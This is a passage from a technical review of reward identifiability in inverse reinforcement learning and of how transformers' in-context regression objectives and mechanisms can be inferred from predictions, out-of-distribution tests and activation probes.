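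*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition that one can check with a computer. The condition uses a matrix that stacks the blocks [I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a)] for all actions a, where T₁(a) and T₂(a) are the matrices of transition probabilities under action a in the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank is one less than the number of columns, 2n, because no policy can reveal the constant.

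If only the discount factor differs, the condition is simpler. The differences between one chosen action's transition matrix and those of all the other actions, stacked into a single matrix, must have rank n − 1. In the example, the matrix for stay minus the matrix for switch has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its rank is 1, as required.

In a numerical test with ten states, five actions and a random reward, Cao and colleagues first fitted rewards to the policy for γ = 0.95 alone, from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. When the researchers added the policy for γ = 0.25, the fits recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

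Some ambiguity remains no matter how many agents are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. An extra reward on sunny days raises the value of all the agent's actions equally, so an observer can't infer it from the agent's behaviour.

The observer also has to know the discount factors. Suppose the agents have the uneven reward and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, but the observer believes the lower factor is 0.4. One reward, unique up to a constant, still explains both policies exactly, but it is wrong. In it, B is worth 8 more than A instead of 10, and the reward for switching from A is 7.2 lower than for staying instead of 9 lower. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that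 with incorrect discount factors, either no reward fits or one fits but may not be the true one. In the paper's experiments with more than two agents, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so observing more agents would probably reveal the mistake.

### Experiments with chosen environments

Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. Their agents always act optimally, without a bonus for randomness, and their rewards depend only on the state. They call an ambiguity "representational" if no experiment could remove it. Shifting a reward by a constant or multiplying it by a positive number creates this kind of ambiguity, because it only changes the units. They call the remaining ambiguity "experimental", because the right environment can remove it.

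In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on the way. Moving the walls so that the two squares lie in different directions can separate these explanations. If the agent then chooses y when x is 11 steps away and y is only 4, the observer also learns something about how much the two squares are worth to the agent.

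An observer with full control over the transitions can measure every reward as precisely as desired. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its state or move to the other one in the pair. The agent's choice shows which of the two it values more, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar tournament finds the worst state. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that puts it permanently in the best state with probability q and in the worst state otherwise.

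Suppose the worst state is worth 0, the best is worth 1 and the state in question is worth 0.3. The agent accepts the gamble at q = 1/2, declines it at q = 1/4 and accepts it at q = 3/8, so the value lies between 0.25 and 0.375. Each further gamble halves the interval. One environment can contain a gamble for every state, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

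Few observers have that much control. Amin and Singh also simulated mazes of 100 squares in which the observer could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 for some square. They propose instead to choose each new maze so that, even in the worst case, the agent's behaviour in it eliminates as many candidate rewards as possible.

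### Harmless ambiguity

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward will be used for. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the reward may depend on the next state as well as on s and a, the policy of an entropy-regularised agent determines its reward up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping. The other, which they call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible next states without changing each action's expected reward. Neither change affects which policies are optimal in that environment, so any reward that fits the data can be used to train another agent there.

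Redistribution can badly distort expected rewards in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal probability, and its expected reward is 2. The rewards on arrival could be 2 and 2, or 4 and 0, or 124.5 and −120.5. If the action now leads to the first place 90% of the time, the expected rewards become 2, 3.6 and 100. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can produce any expected reward for every action whose transition probabilities have changed.

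Potential shaping is safer, but only if we recalculate it for the new environment. Suppose switching now fails half the time, with γ = 0.9 as before. The constant reward still makes the uniform policy optimal, but an agent using the table's entries for the uneven reward would choose to stay about 69% of the time when in A, and to leave about 69% of the time when in B. The entry −9.69 includes a shaping term of −9 for arriving in B, which the agent would now receive even when the switch failed and it remained in A. If the shaping term depended on where the agent actually arrived, the policy would still be uniform.

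### When the planner is unknown as well

The results so far assume that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption because people make systematic mistakes. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases. The observer knows the person's policy and has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) equals that policy.

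Without restrictions on the planner, the observed policy doesn't rule out any reward, because every reward R is compatible with a planner that ignores its input and always returns that policy. So whatever someone does on the person's behalf, some compatible reward gives them at least half the largest possible regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable total reward.

A common response to this kind of problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They construct three pairs directly from the policy:

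- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for the others;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same reward multiplied by −1.

Each of the three pairs needs only a few instructions beyond a description of the policy. No compatible pair can be much shorter than that description, because applying the pair's planner to its reward produces the policy. The three are therefore among the simplest compatible pairs, although none is a sensible account of what the person wants.

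The intended pair is probably longer, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is and, for example, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the policy alone doesn't supply this information, because separating a mistake from a preference requires further judgements. As evidence, they cite studies in which people from different cultures explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational.

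Even if the intended pair were among the shortest, we couldn't use simplicity to distinguish it from its opposite. For any pair (p, R), let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of its input and then applies p. The pair (−p, −R) gives the same policy in every environment and is at most a few instructions longer. For example, a person who is competent at getting what they want behaves identically to someone who wants the opposite and is equally competent at getting the reverse of what they want. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues could replace gradient descent with gradient ascent while hardly affecting performance.

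One objection is that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the intended pair could be the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or looking up an action take little code. This restriction seems fair, at least for the negated pair, because a language that needed a lot of code to change a sign would be a strange standard of simplicity.

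The claim that the intended pair is more complex has weaker support. It is a conjecture, and the evidence for it concerns people. For a program written as a planner with a separate reward function, the intended pair could be as simple as any other pair that produces the same policy. Simplicity would then favour neither the intended pair nor the three artificial ones.

People infer each other's preferences every day and often agree about them, so they must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative, don't come from observation. A popular one, that people are rational apart from random errors, is too strong because many human errors are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that weaker assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient to infer preferences.

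Observing the agent in more environments can't replace such assumptions, because the negated pair produces the same behaviour as the intended one in all of them. Amin and Singh can identify the reward by choosing environments only because they assume that the agent is optimal. But the argument assumes that the observer sees only behaviour. Someone who could examine the planner itself might be able to tell a stored policy from a search.

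### Which results carry over to in-context learners

The two problems correspond as follows.

| Inverse reinforcement learning | In-context learning |
|---|---|
| Reward | Inner objective |
| Planner | Update rule, including its metric and number of steps |
| Policy | Predictor |
| Environment | Distribution of contexts |

The result about unknown planners carries over exactly, because its proof does not depend on choices being sequential. For any predictor and any inner objective, there is a procedure that takes the objective and returns the predictor. Minimising J is the same as maximising −J. The pair with a reward of 1 for each observed action corresponds to the function (a − f(D, x′))², which any predictor f minimises. Knowing the metric narrows down the loss that an update descends, just as knowing the planner narrows down the reward.

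Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify an in-context learner's objective either, but it is less misleading than it is for people. The ridge objective, its negative and the formula for its solution each take one line to write. Each can be computed from the others with a few extra instructions, so their complexities differ only by a small amount that depends on the description language. The intended objective would therefore be about as simple as the alternatives, whereas for people the intended pair is probably more complex than its alternatives.

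We can also treat prediction as a decision problem. The state is the context together with the new input, the action is the prediction, and the reward is the negative of a loss. The prediction does not affect which context comes next, so the term γE[V(s′)] in Cao and colleagues' formula is the same for every prediction. For a network that outputs probabilities, the reward is then α log π plus an unknown amount that depends only on the context and new input, so it does little more than restate the network's output.

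The whole state now behaves like the weather in the result by Rolland and colleagues, so no number of observations will reveal the unknown amounts. These amounts are harmless, since adding ‖y‖² to the ridge objective, for instance, changes its value in every context but never its minimiser. We learn even less from a network that outputs a single number, because any function with the right minimiser fits.

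The theorem about two discount factors works by separating immediate rewards from future ones. It has no useful counterpart for a single prediction, which has no future rewards.

Gambles with chosen odds are a closer parallel, with the decision loss playing the role of the reward. An experimenter could present contexts that leave two answers possible, vary the odds between them, and observe which one the network predicts. In Amin and Singh's procedure, however, the experimenter sets the odds and the agent knows them. The odds a network assigns depend partly on its own prior, so a change in the prior can offset a change in the loss and leave the predictions the same.

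The correspondence is weakest in its comparison between environments and context distributions. When the environment changes, an agent replans for the same reward, and the identification theorems rely on the reward staying the same. A network with fixed weights doesn't replan when the context distribution changes. Its predictor already covers every context, so new contexts only show more of the same predictor, much as observing an agent for longer shows what it does in more states.

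The inner objective changes with every context because it contains the labelled examples. At most, the rule for constructing it could stay the same, for example summed squared error plus a penalty with a fixed λ. Even that isn't guaranteed, because a network that averaged the squared errors instead of summing them would behave as though λ grew with the number of examples.

Retraining the network on a new distribution would be closer to putting an agent in a new environment, but it can change the objective too. For example, in ridge regression with a prior variance of 1, raising the noise variance in the training data from 1 to 4 also raises the best λ from 1 to 4. An observer who assumed that both networks had the same inner objective would be wrong, even though both were trained on squared error.

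## What predictions can reveal about the inner objective

A network that nearly minimises squared training loss must predict nearly the posterior mean on its training distribution, whatever mechanism it uses. So if such a network agrees with ridge regression on Gaussian tasks, the agreement is barely evidence for one mechanism over another. To learn more from predictions, an observer needs contexts where low training loss doesn't already determine the prediction.

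The argument starts from an identity. Let f* be the predictor that outputs the posterior mean of the new label, with the training distribution of tasks as the prior. For any predictor f,

E[(y − f)²] = E[(y − f*)²] + E[(f − f*)²],

where y is the label of the new input and the averages run over training prompts. To prove this, write y − f as (y − f*) + (f* − f) and expand the square. For a given context and new input, f* − f is a constant and y − f* averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes. The excess training loss, meaning the amount above the lowest possible loss, is therefore exactly the mean squared distance between f and the posterior mean. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, give the counterpart for networks that output probabilities. There, the excess log loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Bayesian predictive distribution and the network's.

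The second premise is that training makes the excess small. If the excess is 0.0001, the network's predictions can differ from the posterior mean by more than 0.1 on at most 1% of contexts, because differences that large on more contexts would push the excess above 0.0001. The third premise is that the tasks and noise are Gaussian, which makes the posterior mean the same as ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ².

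A network with low training loss agrees with ridge regression whether it runs gradient descent, uses the kernel formula or has no inner objective. Evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses doesn't change their odds, and a small difference in probability changes them only slightly. If 99% of networks that run gradient descent agreed with ridge regression, and 95% of networks that use the kernel formula did, observing agreement would raise the odds of gradient descent over the kernel formula by about 4%.

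### Where the premises can fail

The identity is proven, but it concerns an average over training contexts. A network could be wrong by 10 on one context in a million and still have an excess loss of only 0.0001. The training loss therefore barely constrains the network's predictions on rare contexts, and doesn't constrain them at all on contexts that never occur in training.

The second premise requires enough capacity and successful training. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that transformers can approximate ridge regression to any precision, and that the number of layers needed for near-optimal linear regression grows only logarithmically. Training comes fairly close to this ideal. In 20 dimensions, Garg and colleagues measured an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, where always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

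Least squares has no error from the 20th example on, because the labels are noiseless. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) found that once contexts had enough examples to determine the task, least squares had an error several orders of magnitude below the transformer's. They conclude that transformers don't emulate least squares even on their training distribution. This is right as a claim about exact computation, but the central argument depends on the tiny difference between the two errors, not on their ratio. The error of least squares was also orders of magnitude below that of their ridge baseline, so a large ratio doesn't show that a predictor belongs to a very different family.

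A network with too few layers can't reach the lowest loss, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Its predictions are more informative because they don't have to match the posterior mean. The third premise can also fail when training reuses a limited set of tasks and the prior is not really Gaussian.

### The experiments of 2022

Akyürek and colleagues compared a trained transformer with several textbook predictors on regression in eight dimensions. Their main network had 16 layers and trained for 500,000 steps on contexts of 40 examples. For two algorithms A₁ and A₂, their squared prediction difference is

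E[ (A₁(D)(x′) − A₂(D)(x′))² ],

where A(D)(x′) is the prediction that algorithm A makes for x′ from the context D. In a second measure, they fitted a linear model to the network's predictions on fresh inputs and compared its weights with those of each textbook method. The textbook methods were nearest-neighbour averages, one step of gradient descent on the whole context, one pass of gradient descent through the examples, ridge regression and least squares.

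With noiseless labels, the network was closest to least squares, differing from it by less than 0.01 at almost every context length. With fewer than eight examples in context, it matched the minimum-norm solution.

They then added noise and varied both σ² and τ². For every combination, the λ that best fitted the transformer's predictions was σ²/τ², the value that minimises the Bayesian's expected error. The central argument implies this result for every mechanism, although it was striking at the time. The result does rule out an architecture that imposes the same amount of shrinkage whatever the training data.

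Their experiment on depth revealed more about the mechanism. With noiseless labels, one-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, although the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Ridge regression with a positive λ isn't optimal for noiseless labels, so low training loss can't explain why the two- to four-layer networks resembled it.

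However, the closest method was only the closest of those compared, which included a single full gradient step but not several. The intermediate networks may have been running a few gradient steps, because stopping gradient descent early acts much like a ridge penalty. Comparing the networks with two, three and four steps could have tested this.

Akyürek and colleagues also varied the hidden size, the number of values a layer stores for each element of the prompt. In eight dimensions, a hidden size of 16 was enough for predictions close to ridge regression. Their construction for Sherman–Morrison updates needs more because it must store a matrix inverse. A symmetric 8 × 8 matrix has 36 distinct entries, so a network of width 16 has no straightforward way to store one at a single position. Predictions from a small network can count as evidence against a mechanism, even though predictions from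 a large network fit all the candidate mechanisms.

### Choosing a context that separates two candidates

Take ridge regression with λ = 1 and one gradient step of size 0.5 from zero on half the squared error. For a context with one example (x, y), their slopes are

xy/(x² + 1) and 0.5xy.

At x = 1 both slopes equal y/2, so no choice of label can separate the two methods. Changing the input does separate them, as these slopes for y = 2 show:

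| Input x | Ridge, λ = 1 | One gradient step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.995 | 1.1 | 0.105 |
| 1.5 | 0.92 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.2 |

If the network's predictions usually differ from those of its best description by about 0.1, testing at x = 1.1 can't distinguish ridge regression from the gradient step, but at x = 2 their predictions differ by twelve times that error. Varying x gradually is better still. As x increases from 1, the ridge slope barely changes at first and then falls, while the gradient step's slope rises in proportion to x. Matching one of these curves across the whole range would be much better evidence than matching it at a single input.

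Whether x = 2 is a fair test depends on the training distribution. Suppose the training inputs came from a standard Gaussian, with σ² = τ² = 1. About one input in twenty would have an absolute value of at least 2, and using the gradient step instead of ridge regression would raise the average loss on one-example contexts by 0.34 from its minimum of 1.66. An observer could therefore rule out this gradient step for any network with an excess loss near zero, without running the test.

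If the training inputs were only +1 and −1, both methods would minimise the training loss exactly. Separating them would then require a test at x = 2, an input absent from the training data. Candidates that minimise the training loss always agree on common contexts, so the tests that could separate them use contexts that were rare or absent in training. The best test is usually the least unusual context for which the candidates' predictions differ by several times the network's normal error.

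The result also applies only to the candidates as stated. A slope of 0.8 at x = 2 would refute a gradient step of fixed size 0.5, but not one whose size depends on the context, since a step of size 1/(x² + 1) reproduces ridge regression for every x. If two descriptions give the same predictor, as a ridge penalty and a Gaussian prior do, no context can distinguish them.

### What unusual contexts can separate

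Outliers help to identify the data-fit term. In the context with inputs 1 and 2 and labels 1 and 3, ridge regression with λ = 1 gives the slope (y₁ + 2y₂)/6 = 7/6. Raising the second label from 3 to 30 moves the slope to 61/6, or about 10.2. With absolute instead of squared errors, the slope is 1 in both cases. An outlier can therefore distinguish squared from absolute error, but not the different ways of computing the ridge solution, because they all respond to it identically.

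Predictions can reveal the penalty when the context has too few examples to determine the weights. With the single example (1, 2) and label 5, the minimum-norm fit predicts 1 for the new input (1, 0). If the penalty is instead the sum of the weights' absolute values, the best exact fit is (0, 5/2), which predicts 0. A second noiseless example in another direction would determine the weights, so both penalties would give the same prediction. But a short context can't show whether the preference for small weights comes from a penalty, a prior or the starting point of gradient descent.

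Changing the noise in the labels tests whether λ is fixed or depends on the labels. Consider two contexts with four examples each, all at x = 1. The labels are 1, 1, 1, 1 in the first and 4, −2, 4, −2 in the second. Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives a slope of 4/5 in both, because both sets of labels sum to 4. A predictor that estimates the noise from the scatter of the labels would shrink the slope more in the second context. Even then, the slope wouldn't show whether the predictor had raised its noise variance or lowered its prior variance.

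Correlated noise provides another test. Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, consider sequences in which each error resembles the one before. They prove that a Bayesian predictor then beats any predictor that minimises squared error as if the errors were independent, by a factor that grows without bound as the correlation approaches 1. This result separates two data-fit terms, although they present it as separating inference from optimisation. Suppose three examples at x = 1 have labels 3, 3 and 0 and equal noise variances, the first two errors have a correlation of 0.9, and the prior is very wide. Treating the errors as independent gives the average, 2. The Bayesian answer is about 1.54, because the first two labels largely repeat the same information. That answer also minimises a squared-error objective that weights the errors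 for their correlation, so either kind of predictor could be an optimiser.

A full predictive distribution can separate candidates that agree on both the mean and the variance. For example, one prior could make the slope +1 or −1 with equal probability, and another could draw it from a standard Gaussian. With no examples in context and unit noise, both priors give the label at x′ = 1 a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. The chance of a label more than 4 from zero is about one in 740 under the first prior and one in 210 under the second. But a network could produce the right distribution by applying Bayes' rule or by minimising a divergence from the posterior, and its output would be the same. The central argument also applies here, because low log loss forces the whole distribution to be nearly right on common contexts.

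### Networks trained on a finite set of tasks

Experimenters can also design the training distribution so that two candidates make different predictions on ordinary contexts. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, drew M weight vectors from a standard Gaussian and used only those for training. Under this discrete prior, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the M vectors, in which vector w⁽ⁱ⁾ has a weight proportional to

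exp( −‖y − Xw⁽ⁱ⁾‖² / (2σ²) ).

The discrete predictor's estimate is a weighted average of the training vectors, so it always lies in their convex hull, whereas ridge regression can give estimates outside it. For example, if the only training slopes are +1 and −1 and the noise variance is 1, the discrete predictor estimates a slope of tanh(3), or about 0.995, from the context x = 1, y = 3. Ridge regression with λ = 1 estimates 1.5.

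Their tasks had eight dimensions, contexts of up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25. With up to about 64 training tasks, an eight-layer transformer matched the discrete predictor, doing well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. To find out which predictor the network was approaching, the researchers increased the number of training prompts per task while keeping the number of tasks fixed. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), more prompts brought the predictions closer to the discrete predictor. Above it, they moved closer to ridge regression, even though the discrete predictor has a lower training loss.

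On new tasks that lay between pairs of training tasks, the network's error matched that of the discrete predictor when it was trained on 32 tasks and that of ridge regression when it was trained on 32,768.

Insufficient training probably doesn't explain this, although 500,000 steps of 256 prompts give each of 32,768 tasks only about 3,900 prompts. When Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller network for four times as long, its threshold didn't move. To test whether imprecise memory could be the explanation, they replaced each point of the discrete prior with a small Gaussian cloud, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this smoothed predictor. The threshold does depend on capacity, since it was lower for the smaller network, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and rose with added layers or width. Weight decay during training lowered it.

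These results contradict a strict version of the second premise. Above the threshold, the network predicts as if its prior were the Gaussian that produced the training tasks, not the finite set it trained on. When the tasks came from a Laplace distribution, networks above the threshold matched the best predictor for a Laplace prior, so ridge regression isn't simply the architecture's default. An observer can therefore learn which prior best describes the predictions, even when that prior isn't the training distribution. The experiment doesn't show how the network computes its predictions.

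Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, ran a similar test with Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from K fixed chains, each with ten possible symbols, and compared its output with that of four Bayesian predictors. Two infer which training chain produced the sequence and use its known transition probabilities. The other two estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. One predictor of each type uses the frequencies of single symbols, and the other uses the frequencies of neighbouring pairs.

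With few chains, the network ended up close to the predictor that identifies the chain from pairs. With many, it switched abruptly during training to the predictor that estimates the probabilities from pairs, which is optimal for new chains. With an intermediate number of chains, K, it first generalised to new chains and later lost this ability as it memorised the training chains, so the prior an observer would attribute to it depends on when training stopped. As K approached a second threshold, the generalising period grew roughly as the inverse square of the distance from it. Gibson and colleagues propose that the network never memorises above this threshold.

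Their comparison sometimes failed to separate candidates because, when K was large, the two predictors based on single symbols were both close to uniform, and a network that resembled one also resembled the other. They also found, in a simplified model, that for certain architectures the kind of circuit that memorises chains can generalise optimally to new ones. Two different mechanisms can then give the same optimal predictions, so no behavioural test on those sequences could tell them apart.

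### Shifted inputs and labels

Hill and colleagues trained transformers on regression in 20 dimensions with all inputs confined to a random 10-dimensional subspace, then tested them on inputs from the perpendicular subspace and from the full space. Least squares works equally well in either subspace. The transformers matched it fairly closely on inputs from the training subspace but failed on perpendicular ones, and their errors grew steadily as the inputs moved from the training subspace to the perpendicular one.

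The failure is strong evidence against the claim that these networks run a general least-squares algorithm on any input. A network might instead project each input onto the training subspace and run least squares on the result. Hill and colleagues tested this too, and this method's errors didn't match the transformer's.

These errors on the new inputs do not rule out an inner objective. The training labels contain no information about the weights in the perpendicular directions, so many priors and predictors fit the training data equally well and differ only on the new inputs. The errors could also come from how the network reads its inputs. Under plain gradient descent, the part of the first weight matrix that acts on perpendicular directions would keep its random initial values, so a sound regression algorithm in later layers would receive scrambled inputs. Retraining only the first matrix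 on unrestricted inputs would test this. If the errors disappeared, the later layers would already have been capable of the regression.

Hill and colleagues obtained very similar results when they restricted the training weight vectors but not the inputs. This version is weaker evidence, because the optimal Bayesian predictor would also fail. Suppose every training task in two dimensions has weights of the form (w₁, 0), with σ² = τ² = 1. For the input (1, 2) and label 2, the posterior mean is (1, 0). This is the right answer given the prior, but it is badly wrong if the true weights are (0, 1). Such a failure rules out least squares, but not a squared-error objective with a strong penalty on the second weight.

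Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, examined precision and label scale. Each problem had 20 noiseless equations in five unknowns. As they added layers, the transformer's mean squared error at first fell faster than that of gradient descent with as many steps as layers, then levelled off near 10⁻⁸, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers. Gradient descent's error kept falling to the limit of the computer's arithmetic, almost a million times lower.

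When a 12-layer transformer was given problems whose true solutions, and therefore labels, were ten times as large as in training, its squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸. Gradient descent from zero with a fixed number of steps is linear in the labels, so its predictions would grow tenfold and its squared error would rise by a factor of 100.

An observer can apply the scaling test without knowing λ, the step size or the number of steps. Ridge regression, least squares and preconditioned descent from zero are all linear in the labels, as long as the preconditioner doesn't depend on the labels, so a single failure rules out the exact version of all three. Passing the test wouldn't help to choose among them, because all three would pass.

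### Failures predicted in advance

Testing candidates on unusual data is more informative when a candidate predicts how the network will fail. Feder and Urbanke did this with random sequences over alphabets of up to 64 symbols. For one set of networks, each symbol stood for a pair of hidden coordinates, and each coordinate followed its own Markov chain. The table matching symbols to pairs stayed fixed throughout training. The Bayesian predictor was given the table and the prior but not the current sequence's transition probabilities.

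In one test, they scrambled the symbols without informing the network or the Bayesian predictor. Under the old table, the two coordinates no longer evolve independently. The Bayesian predictor can still only fit two independent chains, so its excess loss never falls to zero, however long the sequence. If (U, V) is the current pair and (U′, V′) the next, it tends to

H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V),

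where H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A, in bits, once B is known. In one setting, this limit was 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian predictor's excess loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309. A predictor that learned transitions between arbitrary symbols would eventually adapt, so the persistent failure is evidence that the network relied on the old structure.

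In a second test, Feder and Urbanke replaced the transition probabilities of one or both coordinates partway through a sequence. For the Bayesian predictor, changing both should add twice as much loss as changing one. The predicted extra loss was 0.345 bits, and the network's was 0.350. They acknowledge that any predictor that handles the coordinates separately and in the same way would show the doubling. The doubling therefore supports the factorisation, but not the Bayesian account in particular.

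The other two tests examined particular moments in ordinary sequences. When a symbol appears for the first time, the context contains no example of what follows it. If all symbols in a source tend towards the same successors, the Bayesian predictor can still learn something from the other transitions. The networks came within 0.015 bits of it in every setting. In the hardest setting, after 64 symbols, a predictor based only on symbol frequencies did 0.211 bits worse than the Bayesian predictor, compared with 0.012 for the transformer. A network trained on sources without this shared tendency correctly made almost uniform predictions.

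The last test measured how much a predictor gains from using the order of earlier symbols, for instance by raising the probability of whatever followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. Feder and Urbanke trained a second network on shuffled sequences, so that it could learn frequencies but not order, and compared its loss with that of the original network. In one setting, using order reduced the transformer's loss by 0.263 bits and the Bayesian predictor's by 0.262. For sources where order carries no information, trying to use it slightly increased the loss of both.

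The scrambled and changed sources provide better evidence than agreement on the training distribution, because low training loss barely constrains the network's predictions on those sources. Agreement in loss is still weaker evidence than agreement in predictions, because the identity that turns excess loss into a distance from the Bayesian predictor holds only when the test sequences come from the training distribution. For example, if two symbols are equally likely to come next, a predictor that gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has the same average loss as one that gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Feder and Urbanke caution that "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." Comparing the network's probabilities with the Bayesian predictor's, symbol by symbol on the shifted sequences, would show whether their predictions agree, but not how the network computes its output.

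### Wrong objective or poor approximation

When a network fails an unusual test, the candidate objective may be wrong, or the network may be minimising it badly. Without limits on the errors, the second explanation can never be ruled out, because any prediction equals the minimiser of any chosen objective plus some error. Similarly, any behaviour fits any reward if the planner can make arbitrary mistakes. The claim that a network approximately minimises an objective becomes testable only if the observer states beforehand how large the errors may be and in which contexts.

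It is reasonable to allow a standard transformer some error. Liu, Grogan and colleagues prove that a single layer of softmax attention with one head can't exactly square its inputs, so it can't exactly multiply them either. Gradient descent depends on multiplication. Even an eight-layer transformer they trained only to multiply had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁶. The plateau at 10⁻⁸ could therefore come from imprecise arithmetic in a network that follows the right procedure.

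They also trained other architectures, built entirely from sums and products, to carry out individual gradient steps. Applied repeatedly, these models reached errors of about 10⁻¹³, and one generalised to larger labels with an error gap 10,000 times smaller than the transformer's. So a network that does run gradient descent can pass these tests. But the researchers trained these models on the steps themselves and the transformer only on final answers, so the comparison doesn't show what objective the transformer learned.

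Errors from a poor approximation should usually shrink when the network gets more capacity or training, whereas a network with a different objective should converge to different predictions. Raventós and colleagues used this reasoning when they added training prompts and watched which predictor the network approached. The reasoning works less well for contexts outside the training distribution, because more training on that distribution needn't improve predictions outside it.

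The direction of an error can also help distinguish between candidates. Suppose a network trained only on inputs of +1 and −1 gives a slope of 0.9 for the context x = 2, y = 2. Ridge regression predicts 0.8 and the gradient step predicts 2, so if we allow an error of up to 0.1, the result is consistent with ridge regression but not with the gradient step. A slope of 1.4 would differ from both predictions by 0.6. With the same allowance, neither candidate would describe what the network does at x = 2, but either could still be what it computes on inputs of +1 and −1.

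Training another network on a wider range of inputs would not answer the question about the first network, whose slope would still be 1.4. If the new network gave 0.8 at x = 2, the central argument would explain the result, because low loss on the wider distribution requires something close to ridge regression there.

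## What the network's internals can reveal

Networks that make the same predictions in every context can still differ in their weights and activations, so examining these can distinguish their mechanisms. The weakest internal evidence for a candidate algorithm is that the network contains a quantity the algorithm would compute. The evidence is stronger if changing that quantity changes the prediction as the algorithm requires. Even so, researchers have found small networks in which incompatible algorithms pass this test, and an algorithm that passes may have no inner objective.

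### Probing the activations

A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations while the network's weights stay fixed. Akyürek and colleagues probed a transformer trained on four-dimensional regression for the moment vector Xᵀy and the least-squares weight vector. The probes recovered Xᵀy from about layer 7 and the weight vector from about layer 12, but neither accurately from the input layer.

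This order is consistent with an algorithm that first multiplies inputs by labels and then solves for the weights, but several algorithms do that. In the running example, with inputs 1 and 2 and labels 1 and 3, gradient descent, the ridge formula and the Bayesian calculation all use Xᵀy, which is 7, to compute a slope. Only the kernel formula needs neither Xᵀy nor a slope, because it works with one coefficient per example.

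Probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones, so the network apparently encodes both quantities nonlinearly, whereas the theoretical constructions give each quantity its own entries in the activations. But a flexible probe could compute Xᵀy on its own from copies of the inputs and labels. To check, Akyürek and colleagues trained another transformer on tasks that all had the same weight vector, so it had nothing to learn from the context. Probes recovered Xᵀy significantly less well from this network, which suggests that the first network had done at least part of the computation. Probes can't show, however, whether later layers use the quantities they recover.

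### How fast the estimates improve

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, examined how predictions improve from layer to layer. They trained a transformer on noiseless regression, then fitted a new linear readout to each layer to get a prediction from each. They compared these predictions with successive steps of gradient descent and of the iterative Newton method.

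The Newton method approximates the inverse of S = XᵀX by repeating

M ← 2M − MSM,

and its estimate of the weights is MXᵀy. Each iteration squares the remaining error, since I − MS becomes (I − MS)². Gradient descent only multiplies the error by the same matrix each time. The number of gradient steps therefore grows in proportion to the condition number of S, whereas the number of Newton iterations grows with its logarithm.

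Each middle layer of the transformer improved the prediction by about as much as three Newton iterations. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. Inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others slow gradient descent considerably, but they hardly slowed the transformer. These results are strong evidence that the network does not take one plain gradient step per layer.

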